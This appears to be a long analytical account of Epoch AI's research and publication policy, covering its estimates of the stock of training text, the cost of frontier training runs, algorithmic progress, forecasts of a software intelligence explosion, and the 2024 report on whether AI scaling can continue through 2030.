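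The disagreement was still unsettled after GPT-4's release in 2023. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* defends sharing such information but describes this position as controversial, particularly among effective altruists. It also notes that opponents had mostly not set out their arguments explicitly. If so, Sevilla's request for more open discussion was reasonable regardless of how much secrecy was right, because people couldn't evaluate the opponents' arguments without seeing them.

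### What became of the policy

Epoch's later public accounts of how it works omit the 2022 procedure. In June 2025 Sevilla explained at length for Epoch AI how the organisation chose its projects and partners, without mentioning staff objections or the weighing of harm against benefit. The commitments on Epoch's website in September 2026 include publishing all research by default. In such a small organisation, staff probably still raise concerns internally, but readers no longer have a stated policy on objections to hold Epoch to.

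Some of Epoch's work remains private. In 2025 Sevilla attributed this to sensitive government consulting, details of upcoming regulation and company secrets. In 2022 he had described private circulation as part of a policy for avoiding harm.

Epoch's impact reports emphasise reach. For 2024, it reported 229,000 active users on its website, 265% more than the year before, and 1,700 other sites linking to it, up 405%. This growth is a success for an organisation that wants the public to understand AI. By ofer's reasoning, it could be good or bad, depending on whether the new readers became better prepared for AI or just keener to build it, and no one can tell which from counts of users and links.

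Sevilla's answer to the worry about speeding up AI had also changed by 2025, when critics raised it again. He had earlier argued that the effect would be small, but now he asked whether a project's main purpose was public understanding. A project that helped laboratories a great deal could pass this test and still fail the earlier one, which compared harm with benefit. Epoch's neutrality also makes the earlier test hard to apply, because an organisation with no position on whether faster AI is good or bad has no basis for counting it as a harm.

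## 2022 to 2024: estimates of remaining text, training costs and algorithmic progress

Between 2022 and 2024, Epoch's researchers extended their work beyond training compute to estimate how much text developers have left to train on, how much it costs to train a leading model, and how quickly better software reduces the compute a model needs. Their estimate of software progress is the least certain of the three, and forecasts of AI speeding up its own development depend on it most.

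### The stock of text

Larger models need more text. DeepMind's Chinchilla researchers found that training on about 20 tokens per parameter produces the best model for a given amount of compute. Training datasets were growing far faster than the web, so developers would eventually use up what people had written.

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Will we run out of ML data?* that developers would run out of high-quality text, such as books, scientific papers and the better web pages, before 2026 and most likely in 2024. Lower-quality text would run out between 2030 and 2050. The researchers called it unrealistic to assume, as they had, that existing trends would continue and that nobody would find a way to learn much more from the same data. Epoch also polled some of its team, who on average gave a chance of about 20% that a shortage of data would significantly slow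 the growth of training compute by 2040.

For the 2024 version of *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos and colleagues built a new estimate in four steps:

1. They used the size of Google's index as a stand-in for the searchable web. This gave about 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1,200 billion.
2. They multiplied the number of pages by the text on an average page, about 7,000 bytes, and divided by four bytes per token. These central values give about 440 trillion tokens. The published 510 trillion comes from a simulation that allows for the uncertainty in each number.
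3. They removed poor text. Other groups' experiments suggested that, after deleting duplicates, developers could use between 10% and 40% of web text without making their models much worse.
4. They allowed for repetition. Training on the same text several times helps, but less each time. Experiments suggested that repetition could at most be worth having 3 to 15 times as much text. The researchers capped the gain at 5, because a higher one would take a wasteful number of passes.

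For example, keeping a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens and counting each three times gives about 300 trillion, Epoch's published estimate. Its 90% interval runs from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

To project demand, the researchers gave equal weight to two methods. One extends the historical growth of language-model datasets, 2.4 times a year. Starting from the 10 trillion tokens typical of the largest datasets in 2024, this trend passes 300 trillion after just under four years. The other method starts from a forecast of training compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, the formula for training compute gives:

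training tokens = √(20 × training compute / 6)

A training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP would need about 400 trillion tokens. Combining the methods, the researchers estimated a median date of 2028 for using the whole stock of text, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

The date when the text runs out does not depend much on the size of the stock, because demand grows so fast. If demand grows 2.4 times a year, ten times as much text would last only about two and a half years longer. Private messages and closed social media platforms might bring the total to 3,000 trillion tokens, but the researchers calculated that this would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, even if developers could overcome the legal and privacy objections.

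When developers run out of text also depends on how they train their models. A company that expects many users may train a smaller model on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, because a smaller model costs less to run. If developers used five times the recommended number of tokens per parameter, they would exhaust the stock of text in 2027. If they used a hundred times the recommended number, they would exhaust it in 2025. Meta used about ten times the recommended number for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

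The date for running out of good text moved from 2024 to 2028 because Villalobos and colleagues had underestimated the supply. In 2022 they counted about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, roughly half from the web and half from curated collections. Other researchers then showed that carefully filtered web text could produce better models than curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. Evidence that repetition did little harm raised it by another factor of two to five. The demand forecast was much more accurate, since datasets passed 10 trillion tokens in 2024, including the one for Llama 3. The amount of usable text depends on developers' methods, so the 2024 estimate could become outdated in the same way.

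News coverage was more pessimistic than the research. Fortune (2024) described the predicted shortage as a "bottleneck" that could soon hurt OpenAI, and reported Besiroglu's comparison with a gold rush that uses up a finite resource. The researchers expected developers to find a way around the shortage, because laboratories were spending far less on data than on compute and would spend more as text became scarce.

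### Data in 2026

Nobody has shown that developers have reached the limit, and outsiders can't easily check, because many dataset sizes are secret. As a rough estimate from the formula above, Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP would correspond to about 40 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, well within the stock. But *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) says that developers exceed the Chinchilla ratio by up to 100 times for frontier models. At that ratio, the same compute would take about 400 trillion tokens, more than Epoch's central estimate of the whole stock. Both token estimates are probably too high, since part of the compute for recent models goes into reinforcement learning.

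Repeating text in training only partly makes up for a shortage of it. Patel and Han explain that a developer who filters text very strictly has so little left that training takes dozens of passes, which works less well than using a larger dataset of lower average quality. This supports the 2024 decision to cap the gain from repetition.

Synthetic data, meaning text that AI models generate, is the more promising substitute. Models can generate plenty of it. OpenAI's were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. The evidence on its quality was mixed. Villalobos and colleagues noted that synthetic data had worked in mathematics, programming and games, where a computer can check the answers, but that models trained repeatedly on other models' output could lose variety. Data Stewards' *AI summer data winter*, a commentary on Stanford's AI Index, similarly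 reports that mixing real and synthetic text can speed up training but doesn't produce better models than high-quality real text.

By September 2026 the leading laboratories were using synthetic data widely, but Patel and Han thought it was still unclear how far such data could extend a collection of human text. They also attributed many of the gains of the previous two years to reinforcement learning, which works best on tasks that a computer can grade. A shortage of human text may therefore slow pre-training, the initial training on text, much more than it slows AI progress as a whole.

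### Chips and the cost of a training run

Computing power gets cheaper every year, but much more slowly than training runs grow. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) used an earlier Epoch estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys grows by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or about 1.4-fold. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a similar long-run figure, about 1.5-fold a year over six decades. At Epoch's rate, a dollar buys 3.6 times as much computing after four years, while training compute that grows fivefold a year increases 625-fold, so developers have to spend far more. Epoch's rate applies to calculations with 32-bit numbers, and developers have also gained speed by switching to less precise numbers.

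There are two sensible answers to what a training run costs. A company has to buy the chips before it can start, but it still owns them afterwards. Cottier and colleagues therefore calculated both the purchase price and the amortised cost, which is the value that the chips lose during the run. They assumed that chips lose value at the rate at which newer ones improve:

amortised cost of a chip ≈ value at the start × (hours used / 8,760) × 0.32

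Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is the continuous yearly rate equivalent to 0.14 powers of ten per year. A $10,000 chip used on a model for three months costs the project about $800. The researchers included the price of servers and networking equipment in the chip's value, then added the cost of electricity.

For GPT-4, this method gives an amortised cost of $40 million, while the hardware would have cost about $800 million to buy. The amortised cost is the better guide to whether a model was worth training, but a competitor without chips or a rental agreement would have needed to raise the full $800 million to train it.

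Cottier and colleagues applied the method to 41 frontier models, using Epoch's top-ten definition. They found that the amortised cost of a final training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% interval from 2.0 to 2.9. As a check, they multiplied the hours of chip use by cloud rental prices, which gave costs about twice as high but nearly the same growth, a factor of 2.5 a year. Because the two methods agree on growth but not on cost, the trend is more credible than the cost estimate for any particular model. The estimates are less certain for models trained on Google's chips, because Google does not sell them and the researchers had to estimate their value. When those models were excluded, costs grew by a factor of about 3 a year.

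The cost of a final training run also excludes most of the staff and experiments behind a model. For GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B, the researchers estimated the cost of full development. Research staff, including their pay in shares, accounted for 29% to 49% of it, and energy for only 2% to 6%. The staff figures are rough because the researchers had to guess how much time each listed contributor had spent on the project. All the estimates leave out the cost of data-centre buildings and of acquiring data.

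Cottier and colleagues extended the trend to forecast that the largest publicly announced training run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. The low and high ends of their interval for the growth rate would put the cost at about $560 million and $2.3 billion. Amodei, by then chief executive of Anthropic, had claimed that a run would cost close to $1 billion as early as 2024. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that spending on compute was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Those figures show that budgets have continued to grow quickly, but they are not a direct test of the forecast because they cover far more than a single training run.

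### How Epoch measured algorithmic progress

To measure algorithmic progress, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from an equation that DeepMind's researchers had fitted to the performance of language models:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. It falls as the number of parameters, N, or the number of training tokens, D, grows. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never completely predictable. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from data.

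Ho and colleagues added time to the equation by replacing N and D with "effective" parameters and data, which grow exponentially over time even when the actual numbers stay the same. A newer model can then have a lower loss than an older one of the same size, and the difference measures how much software has improved. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data add up to the growth rate of effective compute. If each doubled every 16.8 months, for example, effective compute would double every 8.4 months.

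The researchers collected more than 400 language models that they or others had tested on Wikipedia articles or the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, and had enough information to use about 231 of them. They tried around 90 versions of the equation and checked how well each predicted the results of models left out of the calculation. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

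Over two years, a halving time of 8.4 months reduces the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. A model that took 10^25 FLOP to train would take about 1.4 × 10^24 two years later. The reduction is about threefold at the slow end of the interval and about fortyfold at the fast end, so estimates of when a smaller company could match today's leading model would differ greatly between the two.

To compare how much compute and algorithms contributed to progress, Ho and colleagues extrapolated their result from 2014 to 2023. Better algorithms had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in compute, while actual compute grew about a millionfold. Measured in orders of magnitude, compute therefore contributed somewhat more than half of the progress. They also used Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages how much each factor adds when combined with the others in different orders. With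 this method, they attributed 60% to 95% of the performance gains to compute and 5% to 40% to algorithms.

Those shares are uncertain because developers adopted better methods and larger budgets at the same time. Ho and colleagues did not separate better algorithms from better training text, and they left out improvements made after pre-training. They did not observe a 22,000-fold saving directly, and they warned that recent innovations might give little benefit to very small models.

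The researcher Parker Whitfill also objected that the equation treats all developers as having equally good software at any given time. If the companies with the most compute also have the best methods, the analysis can attribute the effects of one to the other. According to Ho, correcting for this could make the growth rate up to nine times slower.

### The challenge from experiments

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the 22,000-fold gain in experiments. Neil Thompson, who supervised the study at MIT, had also worked on the paper by Ho and colleagues. The team trained small models, changed one feature at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Starting from the LSTM, the most prominent design for language models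 before the transformer, the improvements together cut it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying their separate gains would have predicted 21.7. Including other researchers' estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, data and the way models split text into tokens brought the total to about 76.

Most of the missing gain appeared when the team varied the size of the models. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about eightfold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a more demanding one. Extrapolating to the compute of a typical notable model of 2023, 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, gives an advantage of 352-fold. Switching from OpenAI's older rule for balancing parameters and data to the Chinchilla rule adds a factor of 3.7, and the remaining improvements add 2.6. Multiplied together, these factors give a gain of about 3,360-fold. Measured in orders of magnitude, 88% of that gain comes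 from the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, whose benefits depend on how much compute a developer uses.

These results give a growth rate of 2.1 times a year, not very far below Ho's, but they challenge Ho's explanation. Ho and colleagues had described a steady improvement over time. According to Gundlach and colleagues, much of the measured progress may have come from applying two innovations with ever more compute. Developers with little compute would have gained far less. At 10^16 FLOP, the saving over a decade could be only about 20-fold, compared with 32-fold from Moore's law.

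The growth rate can also depend on which old model researchers compare new ones with. Suppose a developer trains larger and larger mixture-of-experts transformers. Their efficiency seems to improve by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with size, but it stays at about twice that of ordinary transformers.

The experiments leave considerable doubt. Ho pointed out in the Epoch AI newsletter in February 2026 that the LSTM tests stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the team had to extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude. Over that range, a small error in the slope makes a large difference. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the result is sensitive to the LSTM's slope and that more careful tuning might have made the LSTMs scale better. Even so, they directly tested the dependence on scale, which Ho and colleagues could only mention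 as a caveat, and their results make it hard to dismiss.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that the standard model is wrong but suggests another reason for the pattern. Researchers may have found methods that suit large models because their companies were building larger models. If compute stopped growing, they might look for and find other kinds of improvement.

### Better data and Epoch's later estimates

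Better training text may also explain fast progress. Beren Millidge argued this in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, and Ho's doubts about the term "algorithmic progress" reflect that argument. Patel and Han tested a similar idea by training small models with different combinations of methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the newest methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. When they changed both together, efficiency improved by a factor of only 1.57 a year. They cautioned that strict filtering may help small models more than large ones, and that their experiments were too small to capture many of the benefits of newer methods.

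Epoch's own estimates have meanwhile gone up. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which Google DeepMind commissioned, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Its main method gave an improvement of about sixfold a year. Directly comparing models of similar ability gave about tenfold, but individual results ranged from twofold to 400-fold.

In his February 2026 article, which gives his own opinion and not Epoch's, Ho accepted much of the criticism. He wrote that almost all existing estimates, including his, had been misleading about where the gains came from. He thought better data and the dependence on scale were both important, but neither fully explained the numbers. He also raised his best guess to about 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, partly because he now included improvements made after pre-training.

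The table shows how much the choice of estimate matters. The last column is the yearly gain squared.

| Estimate | Basis | Gain per year | Saving over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language models from 2012 to 2023 | 2.7× | 7× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark scores, main method | 6× | 36× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated to larger runs | 2.1× | 4× |
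| Patel and Han | Experiments at up to 10^19 FLOP | 1.57× | 2.5× |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | Judgement, including post-training | 10× | 100× |

These estimates measure somewhat different things, so averaging them would make little sense. The experiments isolate particular changes at small scale, while the larger estimates include more kinds of improvement but rely on messier data.

### Forecasts of AI speeding up its own development

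Forecasters often multiply software gains by the growth in compute. *From AGI to ASI*, for example, combines factors of 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms, and rounds the result down to tenfold annual growth in effective compute. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation by Ege Erdil, Besiroglu and colleagues, cites the eight-month halving time but concludes from the wider evidence that the compute needed for AI tasks halves about once a year. Epoch AI combines its trends in chip prices, algorithms and budgets to estimate how long a training run can sensibly last, since a developer who starts later can use better chips and software.

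Reports do not always give the full uncertainty of the estimates they cite. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues for a gain of roughly two to six times a year, which matches the study's original interval. In February 2026, Ho gave a much wider interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year, recalculated with updated data.

As long as compute keeps growing, multiplying the rates may work reasonably well even if many software gains depend on scale, because developers keep doing the larger training runs that those gains require. The dispute matters much more for a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating without more chips or human researchers. AI systems would make AI research more efficient, so the same chips could support more research, which would produce the next improvement. Because the number of chips is fixed, only better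 software could keep this process going.

Whether progress accelerates depends on the returns to research. Each improvement tends to be harder to find than the one before. If doubling the total research effort more than doubles efficiency, the gain is more than enough to supply the next doubling of effort, and progress speeds up. If it less than doubles efficiency, progress slows down. A faster measured rate of algorithmic progress implies higher returns from the same past effort, so the estimate can determine whether a forecast shows progress speeding up or slowing down.

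*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models how the chance of an intelligence explosion depends on the rate of efficiency progress. In the model, an explosion requires AI systems both to take over more kinds of research task and to do more research with the same compute. Using the 8.4-month halving time, Tadepalli estimates returns of 1.07 on efficiency, just above the threshold of 1, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurs in 49% of all simulations, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing everything else in the model.

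This argues strongly for measuring algorithmic progress better, but it is a weak basis for a probability. Tadepalli's model concerns the compute used to run AI researchers, while Ho and colleagues measured the compute used to train models. The model also deliberately leaves out the possibility that a shortage of training compute could stop the process, which is the main implication of Gundlach and colleagues' work.

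A simple equation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates how AI researchers could go on inventing better methods without producing better models. If capability equals the quality of algorithms multiplied by training compute, doubling the quality of the algorithms always doubles capability. But if algorithms help only up to the level that the available compute can support, a laboratory with 5 units of compute and algorithms of quality 10 would gain nothing by improving them to 20, because it already has too little compute to make full use of its algorithms.

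Ho concluded that an explosion was less likely than he had thought, though still possible. His higher estimate of software progress made it more likely, but he judged that the dependence on compute outweighed this. He put the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a single year at around 15%.

If most progress comes from better data, the limit on training compute may matter less. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, observed that many past improvements in training data are the kind that automated researchers could find by training models on different datasets and comparing the results. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that the need for data would slow an intelligence explosion but would probably not stop it from accelerating.

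## August 2024: the report on whether scaling can continue through 2030

On 20 August 2024, Epoch AI published *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, a long report by Sevilla and colleagues on whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade. At that rate, the compute used in the largest training runs would increase about 4,000-fold in six years, from about 5 × 10^25 FLOP to about 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030. Few technologies have grown as fast. Mobile phone adoption doubled each year at its peak, and human genome sequencing grew 3.3-fold a year between 2008 and 2015.

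The researchers asked only whether such growth was technically feasible, not whether anyone would pay for it. They considered four possible limits: electric power, chip production, training data and latency, meaning the small delays in a computation that extra chips can't remove. They estimated how large a training run each would allow by 2030. Their ranges are 80% intervals, with a 10% chance that the value is below the range and a 10% chance that it is above.

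### Power at a single site

The power calculation starts with Nvidia's H100 chip, which draws up to 700 watts. The rest of the server and the network roughly double that, and cooling and power distribution add another 20%, so a data centre needs about 1,700 watts per chip. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,000 H100s, which required about 27 megawatts.

A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be about 5,000 times larger than Meta's, but Epoch AI expected three changes to reduce the power it needed:

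- Chips were getting 1.28 times more efficient each year, which makes them about 4 times more efficient by 2030.
- Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would double the work done per watt.
- Training runs were getting 20% longer each year. By 2030 they would last 3 times as long, which spreads the same work over more time.

Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24. Dividing 5,000 by 24 gives about 200, and 200 times Meta's 27 megawatts is between 5 and 6 gigawatts (GW), which the researchers rounded to 6. All the data centres in the United States were using a little over 20 GW on average.

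The same method also converts a given power supply into a training run:

training compute = (power / power per chip) × peak speed × utilisation × training time

Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly considering a campus of up to 5 GW, under the name Stargate. For a campus of that size, the calculation goes as follows:

- 5 × 10^9 watts / 1,700 watts = 2.9 million chips.
- An H100 can do 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second. With the fourfold gain in efficiency, a 2030 chip would do 8 × 10^15 for the same power, so all the chips together would do 2.4 × 10^22.
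- At 40% utilisation, the figure the researchers used for chips, that falls to 9.4 × 10^21.
- Over 300 days, or 2.6 × 10^7 seconds, the total is 2.4 × 10^29 FLOP.

The researchers' published figure is 2 × 10^29 FLOP, but they got only 7 × 10^28 with a 100-day run. Elsewhere in the report, they assumed that training runs would last between two and nine months. At the rate worked out above, even their largest campus would need about eight months, near the top of that range, to reach the trend's 2 × 10^29 FLOP.

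Epoch's full range for a single site was 1 to 5 GW, which would allow 1 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP. The low end was fairly safe because Amazon already had a contract for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, although two utilities were challenging it. The high end was more speculative. The head of NextEra, the largest American utility, had said that suitable sites for 1 GW existed but that finding one for 5 GW would be hard. Northern Virginia, the country's largest data centre hub, had about 5 GW of capacity spread across nearly 300 data centres.

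A year later, *Power demands of frontier AI training*, by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute, estimated that the largest training run of 2030 would need 4 to 16 GW. By then Epoch's researchers expected training runs to lengthen by only 10% to 20% a year, because developers want to adopt new methods quickly. Shorter runs need more power to do the same amount of computation. The newer estimate covers only demand, so it does not show that anyone could supply 16 GW.

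### Power across several sites

A company could get around local shortages by splitting one training run between data centres in different regions. To estimate how much power it could use, Epoch AI worked through four steps:

1. American data centres had about 40 GW of capacity. At 15% growth a year, they would have about 90 GW by 2030.
2. Uses other than AI took up about 37 GW. At 8% growth, they would need about 60 GW.
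3. That would leave about 30 GW for AI, ten times as much as at the end of 2023.
4. The company with the most capacity might have a third of it and use 80% of that for one training run. This makes 26% of the total, or about 8 GW.

Step 3 subtracts one large number from another, so the result is very sensitive to the growth rates. If total capacity grew by 10% a year instead of 15%, about 12 GW would be left for AI, and at 20% about 60 GW would be left. This helps explain why the report's final range was so wide, from 2 to 45 GW, or 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP. The subtraction also treats other uses as fixed, although cloud companies could give AI some of their existing capacity if it paid better.

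Distant data centres have to exchange updates after every batch, the group of training examples that a model processes before adjusting its parameters. Distance alone does not seriously limit training. The signals for one update would take only 0.11 seconds, even around an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre. That leaves time for 240 million updates in 300 days, enough for a run of about 6 × 10^31 FLOP with 60 million tokens in each batch.

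The volume of data is a bigger problem. Sending the updates for a model with 16 trillion parameters through a single 2024 network switch would take about five seconds, which limits training to 3 × 10^28 FLOP. But companies can install more switches and cables for a small fraction of the price of the chips. The researchers expected connections that could support training runs of 3 × 10^29 to 2 × 10^31 FLOP by 2030.

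The researchers also considered whether companies could pay for new power stations. Building and running gas plants would add about 20% to the cost of H100s, rising to 40% for the chips of 2030. A company already spending so much on chips could afford this, but new transmission lines took about ten years, and new power plants waited an average of five years for a grid connection. The researchers therefore assumed that supply would not grow faster than utilities and analysts were forecasting. Their estimate of the power limit is conservative because those forecasts did not allow for an all-out effort to build more.

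### Chip production

A six-month training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would take 16 million H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation. If one laboratory could get about a fifth of the world's supply, manufacturers would have to produce 80 to 100 million of them. Nvidia was expected to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024.

The main shortages were in high-bandwidth memory and in advanced packaging, the process that joins the memory to the processor. Making the processors themselves was less of a problem, since two million H100s would use only about 5% of the relevant production capacity at TSMC, which makes them for Nvidia. TSMC was more than doubling its packaging capacity in 2024 and planned to increase it by 60% a year through 2026. Based on such plans, the researchers assumed that production of AI processors would grow by 30% to 100% a year, which would multiply annual production by between about 5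 and 64 over six years.

Their median projection was that a single training run could use 100 million H100-equivalents, after allowing for competing laboratories and for the chips that serve users. The similar number above was the worldwide supply needed to stay on trend. With that many chips for one run, a developer could reach 9 × 10^29 FLOP, more than four times the trend. The 80% interval was 20 million to 400 million chips, or 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 FLOP.

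### Text, images and video

For text, Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens, more than 30 times the largest known training dataset. Under the Chinchilla rule, a developer with 30 times as much data also trains a model with 30 times as many parameters, which takes 900 times as much compute. The result is about 8 × 10^28 FLOP, less than half the compute needed to stay on trend.

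The researchers therefore added images and video. They estimated that there were about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video online, and counted each image or second of video as 22 tokens of text. That adds about 400 trillion tokens, nearly as much as the web's text. The figure of 22 comes from one very compact way of encoding images. Other evidence suggested anything from 2 to 290, and the researchers called their conversion extremely rough.

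After allowing for data quality and repeated use, Epoch AI estimated that 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens would be available, enough for training runs of 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. Training compute grows with the square of the data, so a fiftyfold range in tokens becomes a several-thousandfold range in FLOP.

It is also unclear whether video can replace text as training data. Training a model on a lot of video should improve its understanding of video, but there was little research on whether it also improves writing or reasoning. If it doesn't, the text limit still applies to much of what developers want from language models. The data estimate depends more on this question than on the exact number of images.

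The researchers left synthetic data out of the total, although they expected it to help. They estimated how much compute it might take to generate. Suppose a developer has a model with N parameters and wants to train a new one with ten times the compute. The old model can produce better text by reasoning step by step, which takes about ten times as much compute as answering directly. At 2 operations per parameter, that is 20N operations for each token. The new model would have √10 times as many parameters, so training it on that token would take 6 × √10 × N operations, or about 19N. Generating the data would therefore take about as much compute as training on it.

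Doubling the compute for a model delays it by only half a year when compute budgets grow fourfold a year. But the estimate assumes that step-by-step reasoning makes the text good enough to learn from, which nobody had shown at the scale of a frontier model as of 2024.

### The latency limit

A model processes data through its layers in order, and has to finish one batch before it starts the next. More chips can speed up the work within each step, but the steps still have to happen one after another. Training therefore can't be faster than this:

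minimum training time = delay per layer × number of layers × number of batches

In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) measured a minimum delay of about 4.5 microseconds for one matrix multiplication on Nvidia's A100 chip. Sharing the result between chips in the same server adds about 9.2 microseconds. Each layer needs four multiplications in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, so each batch takes at least 8 × 13.7, or about 110, microseconds per layer.

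Epoch AI rounded this up to 120 microseconds and assumed batches of 60 million tokens. The largest model a developer could train in nine months would then have 700 trillion parameters and take 6 × 10^31 FLOP to train. By the researchers' rule for model shape, it would have about 900 layers, so each batch would take at least a tenth of a second, and training would require over 230 million batches.

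Such a large run would also need communication between servers, which is slower. With a delay of 400 microseconds per layer, the limit falls to 7 × 10^30 FLOP. The report's final range for the limit was 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 FLOP, at least 15 times the trend's projection.

### How the limits combine

A training run needs power, chips, data and time together, so the lowest limit decides how large it can be.

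| Limit | Estimate for 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one site | 1 to 5 GW | 1 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power, several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | 290 to 440 microseconds per layer | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 |

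The researchers concluded that training runs of up to about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be feasible, with power the most likely limit and chips the next. Extrapolating the trend gives the same figure for 2030. On a logarithmic scale, this figure is in the middle of the range estimated for power across several sites, so the trend only just fits within the estimated power supply.

Some of the report's wording looks too confident. The researchers described a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP as "likely" in several places and as "very likely" possible in one. As a rough check, if each published range is treated as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the limit would allow a run of that size is about 50% for power, about 80% each for chips and data, and close to 100% for latency. The chance that all four would allow it is about a third if the limits are independent, and could be as high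 as a half if they rise and fall together.

In the researchers' simulation, growth in power capacity and growth in chip production had a correlation of 0.5, because investors who buy more chips will probably also pay for more power. Both calculations depend on the length of the run and on one company's share of the supply. This puts the answer between a third and a half. The case for "likely" therefore depends on a judgement that utilities would build more than they were forecasting if AI companies paid them to. That judgement is reasonable, but the report's calculations don't establish it.

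Two correlations in the simulation appear to have the wrong sign. The published table lists a positive correlation between growth in power capacity and the length of training runs, on the grounds that developers short of power will train for longer, but that reasoning implies a negative correlation. The entry for chip production has the same problem. If the simulation used these values, it combined plentiful supplies with long runs too often, which would make the ranges too wide but not move their centres much.

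### The step from GPT-2 to GPT-4

Epoch AI compared the possible growth in training compute by 2030 with the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. A model trained with 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, which itself used 10,000 times as much as GPT-2. GPT-2 could write passable paragraphs and little else, while GPT-4 could solve fairly difficult problems, so the researchers suggested that the next step might bring an equally drastic advance.

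The comparison is exact for compute but only a rough guide to ability. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph approximate the part of a model's loss that training can remove as inversely proportional to the sixth root of training compute. A 10,000-fold increase in compute then divides that part by about 4.6. If it starts at 100, one such increase brings it down to 22 and another to about 5. Both reduce it by the same proportion, but the first removes 78 points and the second 17. Nobody has a reliable formula for converting these points into useful abilities, and a small drop in loss can matter a great deal.

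GPT-4 also had better methods and data behind it than GPT-2, and the dispute over algorithmic progress shows how hard it is to separate the effects of methods, data and compute. Training compute grew tenfold a year in the four years between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. Going from GPT-4 to 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030 would take seven years, at about 3.7-fold a year. Developers would have more time to improve their methods, so a 2030 model could differ from GPT-4 by more than its training compute implies.

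### Can utilisation stay at 40%?

The power and chip limits are both proportional to utilisation, so halving utilisation would halve the largest possible training run. Meta's figures for Llama 3.1 imply a utilisation of a little under 40%, but Meta used only 16,000 chips. When a developer spreads a model across millions of chips, each chip has less work to do and may spend more time waiting for data.

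In November 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month training runs on H100s to find the point where utilisation fell below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. That point came at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, a tenth of the training compute that the trend projects for 2030. Faster chips alone do not solve the problem. The threshold for the older A100 was slightly higher, at 3 × 10^28 FLOP, because Nvidia had roughly tripled the computing speed of its servers between the two generations but only doubled the speed of the network between them.

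The August report mentions this problem in a note, where the researchers wrote that they expected slow memory to limit training on current hardware before latency did, but they did not include it in their calculation. This is a serious omission because it concerns the two limits they thought most likely to matter.

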